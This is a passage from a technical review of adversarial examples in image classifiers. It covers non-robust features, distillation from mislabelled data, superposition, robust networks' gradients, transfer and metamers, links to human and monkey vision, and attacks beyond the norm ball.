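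The measurement counts whatever fools several networks as a feature of the data, though networks of the same design could in principle share a bug. Crawford and colleagues have other evidence that bugs differ from features. When they slightly cropped, flipped, rotated or recoloured attacked images, 95% of the ordinary ones kept the attacker's label, but 86% of the non-transferring ones went back to the correct label. They also tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. At a budget of 1/255, it cut the share of attacks scoring below 0.01 from 23.1% to 0.5%. The average L2 perturbation needed to change the shared features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. Sharpness-aware minimization therefore removed most of the bugs but left the features as fragile as before, which is good evidence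 that the two have separate causes.

### Learning from wrong labels in general

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn from unperturbed images with wrong labels. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, reaching about 63% accuracy, and used it to label the training images. Wallace then discarded every image it had labelled correctly. A new network trained on the remaining 18,768 images, with their wrong labels, classified 49.7% of test images correctly.

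Wallace used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels reached 91% accuracy on real digits. Wallace concluded that all such results are forms of distillation, in which one network learns from another's answers. On this view, the perturbations are not needed for learning, because even wrong answers contain information about the network that gave them. Language models can similarly pick up hidden signals from other models' output.

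A simplified calculation shows how distillation from attacked examples can work. Take the 100 points at right angles from the example of implicit bias, each of length R, and the same linear classifier, whose weights w are the label-weighted sum of the points. Every point lies R/10 from the boundary. An attacker moves each point 0.15R straight across the boundary and gives it the opposite label. If a second classifier adds up the altered points in the same way, its weights are

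−w + 1.5w = 0.5w.

The −w comes from the original points, which now have the wrong labels. The 1.5w comes from the perturbations, which are individually small but add up because they all lie along w. The second classifier gives the same answers as the first, and classifies every original point correctly even though every label it was trained on was wrong.

The calculation works for any labels, including random ones. Wallace showed a similar result with 32 random points and random labels, where a network trained only on adversarial examples got 23 of the original points right. Recovering the first network's answers on its own training data is therefore no evidence of useful features, but accuracy on new images is, because it also depends on whether what the first network learned holds beyond that data.

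Engstrom and colleagues gave essentially this reply. They agreed that distillation was taking place and said that it passes features from one network to the other. If the first network's features did not generalize, the second network would not either. They added that distillation alone does not explain Nakkiran's result, since his examples also carry the first network's answers, but a network trained on them learns nothing useful.

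The reply is convincing, but Wallace's experiments limit what learning from wrong labels can prove. If a half-trained network calls a horse on grass a frog because of the green background, a new network can learn from this mistake to associate green, a visible and robust feature, with frogs. Only the deterministic-target set shows that the learning comes from non-robust features, because the robust features in that set are misleading.

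Theorists have since explained why perturbations that look like noise can carry information about the classes, though in networks much simpler than a ResNet. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) analysed networks with one hidden layer trained on examples at right angles to one another. It showed that many kinds of perturbation, even changes to a few pixels, contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalize, and that the new network's decision boundary matches that of a normally trained one except in certain regions. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by the same researchers, proved similar results for any data distribution, provided the network is wide enough.

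### Are the features real?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argued that a truly useful feature should help with more than one way of learning. They compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels: matching two altered copies of the same image, filling in hidden parts, and removing added noise. After using each method, they trained a linear classifier on what the network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved on natural images.

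On CIFAR-10, the robust set scored at least 0.79 with every method, while the non-robust set scored only 0.31 with the worst. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class collection, the non-robust set scored 0.65 with supervised training but only 0.07 with the copy-matching method. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning. Attacks also depended on the training method, transferring well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between networks of the same architecture trained by different methods.

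This is consistent with the 2019 experiments, which defined usefulness as correlation with the label. A method trained without labels is unlikely to learn a faint pattern that is useful only for predicting them, even if the pattern is real. The poor transfer between methods is more of a problem. Ilyas and colleagues had suggested that networks learn the same fragile features because these are in the data, but it now seems that the networks also need the same training objective.

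*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, predictive parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers or a dog's nose, so they need not be artefacts unrelated to what people see. Non-robust features may also mislead a network without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a group of unmodified test images on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary models' errors to non-robust features. Both ideas are compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' definition of usefulness, which is an average over all images.

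The robust set has fared worse than the mislabelled ones. Li and colleagues tested networks trained on it with AutoAttack, the four attacks Croce and colleagues use for their ranking. Under L2 with a budget of 0.5, robust accuracy was 18.9%, close to the original 21.9%. Under L-infinity, it was only 12.4% in one test with a budget of 4/255. Crawford and colleagues measured 42.2% at 3/255 and 2.0% at 8/255, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for adversarial training.

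Crawford and colleagues expected the gap to come from bugs, but most of the successful attacks at 8/255 changed features that other networks shared. They also used the network trained on the robust set to build another set by the same procedure. Its images looked like those of the original non-robust set, with the starting picture still visible and little sign of the labelled class. Ordinary training had evidently found new non-robust features in images that were supposed to contain only robust ones. The robust set therefore does not isolate the robust features, though it still shows that changing the data can change a network's robustness.

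### Superposition

Elhage and colleagues, who study what goes on inside networks, offered a rival explanation in 2022. They proposed that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which they called superposition. The overlap does little harm when only a few features are active at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, activating each by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the target. This resembles Goodfellow and colleagues' linear account, with internal features in place of pixels.

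Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition causes adversarial vulnerability, using tiny networks that compress 100 known features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The researchers controlled superposition by varying how rare the features were, since rarer features produce more of it in these networks. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for a dip in vulnerability where pairs of features pointed in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition.

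Nobody can measure superposition directly in large networks, so Gorton and Lewis assessed it indirectly with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that approximate another network's activations using a small number of features. They assumed that more superposition makes these reconstructions less accurate. The reconstructions were more accurate for robust ImageNet networks than for ordinary ones. In the last stage of an ordinary network, PGD also raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they could not change superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, so they cannot say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

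They explain the mislabelled-image experiments by saying that a perturbation activates combinations of useful circuits. This explanation is less complete than the 2019 one, because the way features overlap depends on how a particular network arranges them. A second network would learn nothing general from the first one's overlaps unless it arranged its features in much the same way. Overlaps specific to one network would behave more like Nakkiran's bugs.

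The two accounts can both be true, since one is about which patterns are in the data and the other is about how a network stores them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects them. Adversarial training makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. The dropped features had overlapped more on average than the ones the network kept. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), the conditions for superposition are common in current networks. For example, a standard ResNet-18 predicts 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions.

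### How much of the claim stands

The central finding has held up well. Perturbations from ordinary attacks contain information about the target class that is also present in real images, and a new network can learn from it even when everything visible in the training images indicates a different class. Nakkiran, Goh and Crawford's group all reproduced this. At a perturbation size of 8/255, these non-robust features seem to account for nearly all the attacks that PGD finds on an ordinary network.

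The title "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" claims too much, as the paper's authors accept. Some adversarial examples are bugs, and at very small perturbation budgets most are. The experiments show that non-robust features are sufficient for moderate accuracy, but not how much of an ordinary network's 95% accuracy depends on them. The 87.7% accuracy from the non-robust set does not measure this, because nothing limited how far its images could move from their starting points, so they may contain robust features too. Seven years later, researchers can transfer non-robust features from one network to another but still find it harder to describe them.

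By the novelty test, this is still among the field's best results. It explains attack transfer and correctly predicted which architectures would be more susceptible. Nakkiran also used it to derive a different kind of attack. By symmetry, someone who could imperceptibly alter every training image, without changing the labels, should be able to make the trained network give the previous class in the list about 44% of the time, for example by calling cats birds.

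### Whether the finding needed the norm ball

The definitions don't include a norm, since Δ can be any set of perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a theoretical model of two Gaussian classes, in which vulnerability comes from a mismatch between the attacker's measure of distance and the one that suits the data.

An example with two independent features shows the mismatch. The first has a mean of ±1, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 1. The second has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Each predicts the class correctly 84% of the time, and the best combination of the two is right 92% of the time. But that combination gives the second feature ten times the weight, and the distance from a typical example to the boundary falls from 1, using the first feature alone, to about 0.2. The second feature is "non-robust" because L2 distance treats all directions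 alike. If changes were measured in units of each feature's own standard deviation, the two features would be equally fragile.

The experiments did not depend on one particular norm. Ilyas and colleagues used L2, Nakkiran obtained the effect with both L2 and L-infinity, and the theory of Kumano and colleagues covers changes to a few pixels. The non-robust set involved no norm ball, and Wallace's sets involved no perturbation. Prach and Lampert found part of the result by filtering images instead of attacking them, using the low-variance directions of CIFAR-10. Their finding shows that faint patterns predict the label, but not that attacks on ordinary networks work by changing those patterns.

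To support that conclusion, the experimenter needs a set of allowed changes that meets three conditions. The changes must be small enough to leave the visible class intact, or the labels will not be wrong. They must be unable to reverse robust features, or the deterministic-target set will not serve its purpose. They must also be varied enough for an optimizer to add a pattern for any class to any image. Rotation meets the first condition but not the last, since rotating an image by a few degrees can add almost no new pattern. Changes limited to fine detail, or capped by a learned measure of visual difference, could probably meet all three.

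So the experiment needed a small, flexible set of perturbations that preserve the label, and the norm ball was the most convenient one available. Researchers already had a fast attack for it, robust networks to use as controls, and a simple rule for what counts as small. The experiment did not depend on whether real attackers follow that rule.

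## What robust models reveal about representations

If adversarial training removes a network's non-robust features, the remaining ones should be closer to those people use. Researchers have tested this by comparing the representations of robust and ordinary networks. A representation is the list of activations an image produces in some layer, usually the last one before the output. The same comparisons test two of the by-products that Mangal and colleagues cite, easier interpretation and better performance on new tasks.

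### Gradients that people can read

A classifier's input gradient gives, for each pixel value, how much the score for a class would change if that value rose slightly. An ordinary network's gradient looks like noise when displayed as an image. Tsipras and colleagues noticed that the gradients of adversarially trained networks tend to highlight things people would consider relevant, such as the edges of an animal.

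The synthetic data suggest a simple reason. The gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights. In the worked example, the accurate but fragile classifier spreads its weight over 900 weak features, while the robust one puts all its weight on the single strong feature.

Gradients can also guide edits to an image, by showing how to adjust its pixels repeatedly to raise the score for a chosen class. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) explain in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* that with an ordinary network, this usually produces a grainier version of the original. Santurkar and colleagues had found that with an adversarially trained network, the image comes to look like the chosen class. Robust classifiers can even generate simple images or fill in missing parts, although they are trained only to choose between labels.

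Classifiers can have readable gradients without adversarial training. Kaur and colleagues found them with randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and combines the answers. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, found them in networks trained with budgets so small that the networks were not very robust but were about as accurate as ordinary ones. Conversely, when Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have readable gradients, the classifiers became substantially more robust.

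### Why the gradients become readable

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation based on where real images lie. Nearly all possible lists of pixel values look like static, so photographs occupy only a thin surface in the space of images. A small change to a photograph can move it along this surface to another plausible picture, or off the surface. The gradient has two parts at right angles, g_on along the surface and g_off away from it.

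One way to make a network robust is to penalize large gradients during training. The trainer then minimizes

loss + λ × (‖g_on‖² + ‖g_off‖²),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. All the training images lie on the surface, so a network can shrink g_off without fitting them any worse. Shrinking g_on has a cost, because the network needs some sensitivity along the surface to distinguish one class from another. A moderate penalty should therefore remove mainly g_off and leave a gradient that points towards other plausible pictures. A very strong penalty should shrink g_on too, at the expense of accuracy.

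Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three methods: the gradient penalty, randomized smoothing and adversarial training. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, can compute how to change a picture to make it more plausible. They measured how meaningful the classifier's gradient was by using LPIPS to compare it with that direction. Under all three methods, the resemblance rose as the robust training got stronger, up to an intermediate strength, and then declined. Sensitivity along the surface stayed roughly constant at first, and once it began to fall, accuracy dropped steeply.

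They also added a letter "A" that carried no information about the digit to images of handwritten digits. An ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and this difference was much larger for a robust network. In their view, a good classifier's gradient should follow only the parts of an image that distinguish the classes.

The explanation doesn't involve an adversary, and it correctly predicted that too much robustness would hurt accuracy. It is incomplete because Srinivas and colleagues haven't rigorously proved that robust training must favour g_off, and they had to estimate the surface with another network. They also warn against judging visual explanations of a model by how they look, because some methods produce striking pictures that don't depend on how the model behaves.

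### Recovering and restyling images

Researchers can also examine a representation by trying to recover a photograph from it, matching activations as Ilyas and colleagues did to build their robust set. In 2019 Engstrom and colleagues found that the result roughly resembles the photograph if the network is robust, but not if it is ordinary. They suggested that robust training makes networks ignore changes that people also ignore, and so makes their features more like human ones. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, gave this hypothesis as a reason to expect robust features to be useful for other tasks.

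Artistic style transfer gave the hypothesis some early support. The technique redraws a photograph in the style of a painting by adjusting an image to minimize two losses. A content loss keeps the image's activations close to those of the photograph, and a style loss matches the image to the painting using a network's first few layers. Style transfer works well with VGG, an older image network, but fails with ordinary ResNets. Nakano reported in the Distill discussion that it does work with a robust ResNet, which suggested that robustness might explain the difference.

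Engstrom and colleagues replied with experiments that complicate this account. AlexNet, another old network, also worked, although neither its predictions nor VGG's are much more robust than a ResNet's. An ordinary ResNet was good enough for the content loss, so only the network behind the style loss seemed to matter. They therefore measured the robustness of single layers, using the ratio

R = (average largest change in a layer's activations within a small ball) / (average difference in its activations between two images).

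A lower R means a more robust layer. The first few layers of VGG and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the robust ResNet. When Engstrom and colleagues used one layer at a time for the style loss, even the last layer of the robust ResNet worked. VGG and AlexNet worked with their early layers but failed with later, less robust ones.

Style transfer seems to need robust layers, but some architectures learn such layers through ordinary training. The evidence comes from looking at pictures produced with a handful of networks, so it is weaker than the accuracy measurements available for transfer learning.

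### Transfer to new tasks

In transfer learning, a network trained on one large dataset serves as the starting point for another task, often one with less data. Networks with better ImageNet accuracy usually transfer better, so one might expect robust networks, which tend to be less accurate, to transfer worse. Salman and colleagues tested this by training four ResNet designs on ImageNet, either normally or adversarially with one of several L2 budgets, and transferring them to 12 other image datasets. In the fixed-feature version, they trained only a linear classifier on the network's last-layer activations. In the fine-tuned version, they continued training the whole network on the new task.

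The best perturbation budget for each task was chosen using one set of random seeds, and accuracy was measured with another. This kept the robust networks from looking better merely because there were more of them to choose from.

| New task | Fixed features, standard | Fixed features, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
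| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Pet breeds | 91.9% | 92.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 68.5% | 73.6% | 86.6% | 87.3% |

With fixed features, the robust network was ahead on every task. Its average gain was 5.2 points, but only 2.7 without the two CIFAR datasets. Fine-tuning reduced the average gain to less than one point, with the robust network ahead on nine tasks, level on one, and behind by less than 0.2 points on two. Robust networks also made better starting points for systems that locate and outline objects.

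Robust networks transferred better despite being much less accurate on ImageNet itself. One architecture scored 73.7% on ImageNet after ordinary training and 56.8% after adversarial training with a budget of 3. When transferred to CIFAR-10, the ordinary network reached 96.1% and the robust one 97.3%. Among equally robust networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy still transferred better, so accuracy and robustness seem to help transfer separately.

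The best budget was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly a tenth as large for most other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that the best budget depends on how much fine detail a task requires. Enlarging the small CIFAR images to ImageNet size turns each pixel into a block about seven pixels wide. A network that ignores small changes loses little on such images, but it may miss the details that separate two similar aircraft. When Salman and colleagues shrank the images in the other datasets to 32 × 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy varied with the budget almost as it had for the CIFAR datasets. The largest gains may therefore reflect ordinary networks' trouble with blurry images as much as the general quality of robust features.

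Other kinds of robustness don't necessarily have the same effect. Training a network on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet repainted in various artistic styles, can make it rely less on texture. Salman and colleagues found that networks trained this way transferred less well than adversarially trained ones on every dataset they compared.

All of these networks were pretrained only on ImageNet, so it is unclear whether the gain would hold in today's large models, which learn from far more data. Transfer performance kept improving with width in robust networks but levelled off or declined in ordinary ones, which gives some reason for optimism. But more pretraining data could easily outweigh a gain of less than one point after fine-tuning. A fair test would need two large models that differ only in adversarial training, which would multiply the already large amount of compute needed for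 training.

### Images that match inside the network

Asking people what they see makes recovering images from representations a more rigorous test. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, did this with model metamers, which are different inputs that produce nearly the same activations in a network. They started from random noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen stage matched those of a photograph. All later stages then matched too, and the network gave both images the same label. People then viewed the adjusted image and assigned it to one of 16 categories.

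About 20 people took part in each experiment. They recognized metamers from the early stages of ordinary networks, but their accuracy fell to near chance for the latest stages, where many of the images looked like noise. Five networks trained on larger datasets also failed the test, as did networks trained without labels.

Adversarial training made metamers more recognizable in every visual network Feather and colleagues tested. It explained more than 85% of the variation in recognition that remained after accounting for other factors (partial eta squared above 0.85). Metamers from late stages were still harder to recognize than photographs.

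Adversarial training does not guarantee this improvement. It teaches a network to ignore small changes that people ignore, whereas metamers test whether the network also ignores differences that people notice. A network could correctly label every slightly altered picture of a cat and still label a great deal of static "cat".

Feather and colleagues also tried several cheaper ways to get the same effect:

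- Training on random perturbations of the same size as the adversarial ones did not give the same benefit.
- Favouring smooth images during the search made an ordinary network's metamers easier to recognize, but not as much as adversarial training did.
- Training on Stylized ImageNet made no detectable difference.

The result for random perturbations need not conflict with the readable gradients that randomized smoothing produces, because smoothing can use much larger noise. An L2 budget of 3 is common in adversarial training on ImageNet, and Ford and colleagues' geometry implies that a random perturbation of that length has little effect. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is about 13 times as long. The control therefore shows that the direction of a perturbation matters at a given size, but it does not rule out that much stronger noise would also improve metamers.

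Adversarial training had a similar effect in hearing. Feather and colleagues trained networks to recognize spoken words and asked people to identify the word in each metamer from 793 possibilities. Training on adversarial changes to the sound wave made the metamers easier to recognize in four of five comparisons. Training on adversarial changes to a cochleagram, a picture of sound modelled on the output of the inner ear, helped more. This suggests that adversarial training does not always work best with the usual norm ball around the raw input.

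Other networks also generally failed to recognize an ordinary network's late-stage metamers, while both people and other networks recognized robust networks' metamers more easily. Each ordinary network thus seems to ignore differences in its own way, and adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. This finding is more specific than the claim that robust networks are generally more like people.

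### How sensitive monkey neurons are

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, attacked biological neurons. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain's main pathway for recognizing objects. Nobody can compute a gradient through a brain, so they fitted a robust network to the recorded responses and used it as a stand-in. With this network, they computed perturbations that should change each site's response as much as possible, then showed the altered images to the monkey. They refitted the network to the new recordings and repeated the procedure over six days.

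For each site, the researchers divided the change in response by how much the response normally varied from one image to another. They calculated the same ratio for units in the layer just before the output of several networks. Units in an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the neurons, while units in two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the neurons. The comparison favours the neurons, because an attack based on an imperfect stand-in for them can only underestimate their sensitivity.

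An L2 perturbation of about 2.5 was enough to make an average site respond to an image from its least preferred category as strongly as to one from its favourite. At size 10, the sites fired 310 times a second on average, compared with 216 for images from their favourite categories. People can hardly see the smallest perturbations that affected the neurons. Fifty people judged whether two images shown in quick succession were identical, and for perturbations of size 1 they were right 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

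The result undermines a common argument for copying the brain, since the stability of primate vision does not appear to come from single neurons. Guo and colleagues suggest that later processing may correct the errors, or that primates are less robust than they seem. But equal sensitivity doesn't imply similar representations, because two units can be equally sensitive to completely different patterns. Their search for a model layer to stand in for the neurons gives better evidence of similarity. Among ResNet-50s trained with different budgets, a late layer of one trained with a budget of 2 matched the neurons best on three separate measures, including how well attacks on the layer transferred to the neurons.

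### Perturbations that influence people

*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) found that perturbations that transfer well between networks also influence people who see an image only briefly. Guo and colleagues note that the study used non-robust networks and a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one.

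Other experiments gave conflicting evidence about how far people and networks respond to the same things. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can anticipate the labels machines give to a wide range of adversarial images, including television-like static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argued that the participants were using superficial cues, such as colour, to make educated guesses from a short list of answers. Agreement fell to near chance when Dujmović and colleagues controlled for the choice of images and answers.

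*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) used stricter controls. In one experiment, 38 people briefly saw images perturbed towards a wrong class and chose between that class and the right one. They made about 4 to 9 percentage points more errors than when the same perturbation was upside down. Turning the perturbation upside down preserves its size but breaks its alignment with the image.

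The next three experiments, each with about 390 people, had no time limit and used budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. In one, participants saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different class, and answered a question such as which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Changing the question changed their answers in the expected direction, so they were not just picking the more distorted picture. Across the three experiments, the average bias was about 3 to 7 points above chance.

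The effect was reliable but small. At 2/255, people chose the answer that the perturbation favoured 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to create it. This supports the view that networks detect real patterns in photographs and that people are slightly sensitive to them too, but it does not show that people and networks give those patterns similar weight.

Perturbations from robust networks can affect human perception much more than those from ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) showed 119 people each picture for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab. With an L2 budget of 30, perturbations from a robust network made people choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. When the perturbation was designed to produce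 a particular category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Letting people look for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

A budget of 30 is ten times the budget used to train the most effective network. Spread evenly over an image, it would change each colour value by about 20 steps out of 255. Guo and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the Gaziv study, had pointed out that an L2 budget above 20 is large enough to paste in an object of the target class. If the perturbation adds a faint bird to a picture of a dog, label propagation fails, and a person who answers "bird" has not necessarily made a mistake.

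As a control, Gaziv and colleagues blended in a photograph of the target class until the change used up the same budget. This had no effect, so a budget of that size is not enough on its own. But blending spreads the change over the whole picture, and pasting in a small object would have been a harder test. Unlike the ordinary network, the robust one could be used to find changes that made people see a different animal. Perturbations still had to be about twice as large to fool people as to fool a similar robust network.

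The comparison covered ordinary and adversarially trained networks, so it can't show that only adversarial training produces the effect. Randomized smoothing also makes gradients readable, so it is an obvious alternative to test.

### Helping people learn

*L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used the same technique with a robust network to strengthen the features of an image's correct class, rather than push the image towards a wrong one. People recognized the enhanced images more accurately in a test with 16 kinds of animal, while standard adjustments to lighting and contrast did not help. A robust network's score for the correct class also predicted which unmodified images people would find difficult, more accurately than earlier methods.

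Talbot and colleagues combined the two abilities to teach beginners to tell apart moth species, skin lesions, or benign and precancerous colon tissue. Training started with easy, strongly enhanced images and moved to harder, less enhanced ones. A control group trained on randomly chosen, unmodified images, and both groups then took a test on new, unmodified images. The assisted learners' margin above chance was 33% to 72% larger than the control group's, and they finished the same number of training trials in 20% to 23% less time. For example, if guessing gives 25% and the control group scores 50%, a 40% larger margin means a score of 60%.

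This experiment is among the strongest evidence for a practical by-product, because the learners performed better on images that no network had altered. It also tests the network's resemblance to people in a way that looking at gradients cannot. However, a network can be a useful guide to what people notice without processing images as they do.

### Does looking human mean representing images as humans do?

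If robustness itself made representations human-like, more robust networks should have more recognizable metamers. Feather and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between the two across 26 visual networks, but it mostly reflected the difference between adversarially trained networks and the rest. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Something about adversarial training seems to make metamers more recognizable, but a network's degree of robustness is a poor predictor of the size of this effect.

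A comparison of two modified AlexNets supports the same conclusion. One network removes fine detail before each step that shrinks the image, which reduces distortions called aliasing. The other begins with a fixed stage modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise to that stage's responses during training. Both changes increased robustness by about the same amount, but the metamers of the first network were much more recognizable than those of the second. This difference appeared mainly in the intermediate stages and was small at the end. Blurring inside the network can therefore reproduce part of the effect of adversarial training.

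Robust networks can also differ in how they organize images internally. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) compared adversarially trained networks with networks whose units respond with random variation, as biological neurons do. Both kinds were more robust than ordinary networks, but their representations had different geometries, which suggests that they achieve robustness by different mechanisms. The brain may use one of these mechanisms or neither.

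Predicting brain activity doesn't settle the question either. Feather and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recognizable a network's metamers were and how well it predicted recordings from four visual areas. Even perfectly recognizable metamers would not be enough. A system that merely copied its input would have them without recognizing anything, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

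## Whether lessons from the norm ball hold outside it

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hoped that a solution inside the norm ball would also work outside it. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the leading MNIST defence of the time, an adversarially trained network that Madry and colleagues had built to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Many researchers had attacked the network within that limit, and none had broken it. Gilmer and colleagues removed the limit and required only that the digit stay readable.

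The first attack changed only the background around the digit, meaning every pixel more than two steps away from strong ink, and reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. The second attack drew a line at a random angle across the image and tried another if the network still answered correctly. It used only the network's answers, and the median number of tries before an error was six.

Carlini and colleagues would not count either attack as a break, because they hold that attacks should keep to a defence's stated threat model, and Madry and colleagues never claimed that their network could handle lines. But Carlini and colleagues also call results from outside the threat model important, because such results can show that a system has limited practical use. The 0% therefore counts against the hope that robustness would spread beyond the norm ball, though it doesn't change the network's robust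 accuracy within it.

### Robustness that came from blank backgrounds

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found out how such a network resists small changes. They trained an MNIST network with the same budget and looked at its first layer, which had learned to apply a threshold to each pixel value x:

ReLU(α × (x − 0.3)),

where α is a positive number. The output is zero for any value up to 0.3 and rises from there. Most MNIST pixels are 0, so an attacker who can add at most 0.3 to them changes nothing that the rest of the network receives. Someone who draws a line sets some of those pixels to 1, and each then contributes 0.7 × α. The network had learned a trick that suits the L-infinity rule and blank backgrounds, much like the rounding layer that Schmidt and colleagues added by hand.

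The thresholds also made the network look more robust than it was. Below 0.3 the output is flat, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no signal that a larger change to that pixel would help. Gradient-based attacks under L2 and L1 (the sum of all the changes) therefore mostly failed. Once Tramèr and Boneh added attacks that don't use gradients, accuracy under an L2 budget of 2 was 11.3%, compared with 8.5% for an ordinary network.

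In *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Sharma and Chen (2017) had already fooled Madry and colleagues' network without using its gradients. They computed perturbations on three undefended networks and relied on them also working against the robust one. Their attack kept a mixture of L1 and L2 size small, which favours large changes to a few pixels. It fooled the robust network on 39.9% to 99.8% of digits, depending on how confidently wrong they required the undefended networks to be. At the lowest confidence requirement, the average perturbation had an L-infinity size of 0.8, far over the budget, but an L2 size of only 2.6. PGD perturbations with the same L-infinity size measured 13.3 in L2. Sharma and Chen judged their own images much less distorted from looking at examples, but did not test this on volunteers.

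An attack can succeed even within the 0.3 budget if the starting image is slightly unusual. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, reduced the contrast of the test digits so that black backgrounds became 30% grey while full ink stayed white. The network still classified 98.1% of these images correctly, but an attack with the usual budget succeeded on 99.95% of the correctly classified digits, compared with 9.7% before. Lower contrast might make any digit easier to attack, so they also shrank the budget in proportion, to 0.21, and the success rate stayed the same.

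One simple explanation is that the thresholds start to respond at exactly 0.3 grey, so they pass on any further brightening. Zhang and colleagues suggest more generally that adversarial training mainly protects images close to the training images. On CIFAR-10, attacks on an adversarially trained network succeeded more often on test images whose representations were farther from those of the training images. This agrees with the evidence that a shortage of data limits robust networks.

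### Rotations and shifts

Rotating or shifting an image slightly is a more natural change than drawing lines on it. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of about 10% of the image's width or height. They tried 775 combinations on each image to find the worst one.

| Dataset and training | Unmodified images | Random rotation and shift | Worst rotation and shift |
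|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, worst of ten rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

Adversarial training inside the norm ball made the MNIST network much worse at handling rotations and shifts. The CIFAR-10 network did slightly better in the worst case, but still failed on nearly every image. Engstrom and colleagues described the two kinds of robustness as largely independent.

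PGD, the standard attack, also worked poorly on rotations and shifts, even though it had only three numbers to choose, an angle and two shifts. It left the ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 62.7% accuracy, while picking the worst of ten random transformations reduced accuracy to 20.1% and trying every combination on the grid reduced it to 2.8%. The loss has many small peaks as the angle and shifts vary, and an attack that only climbs gets stuck on one of them.

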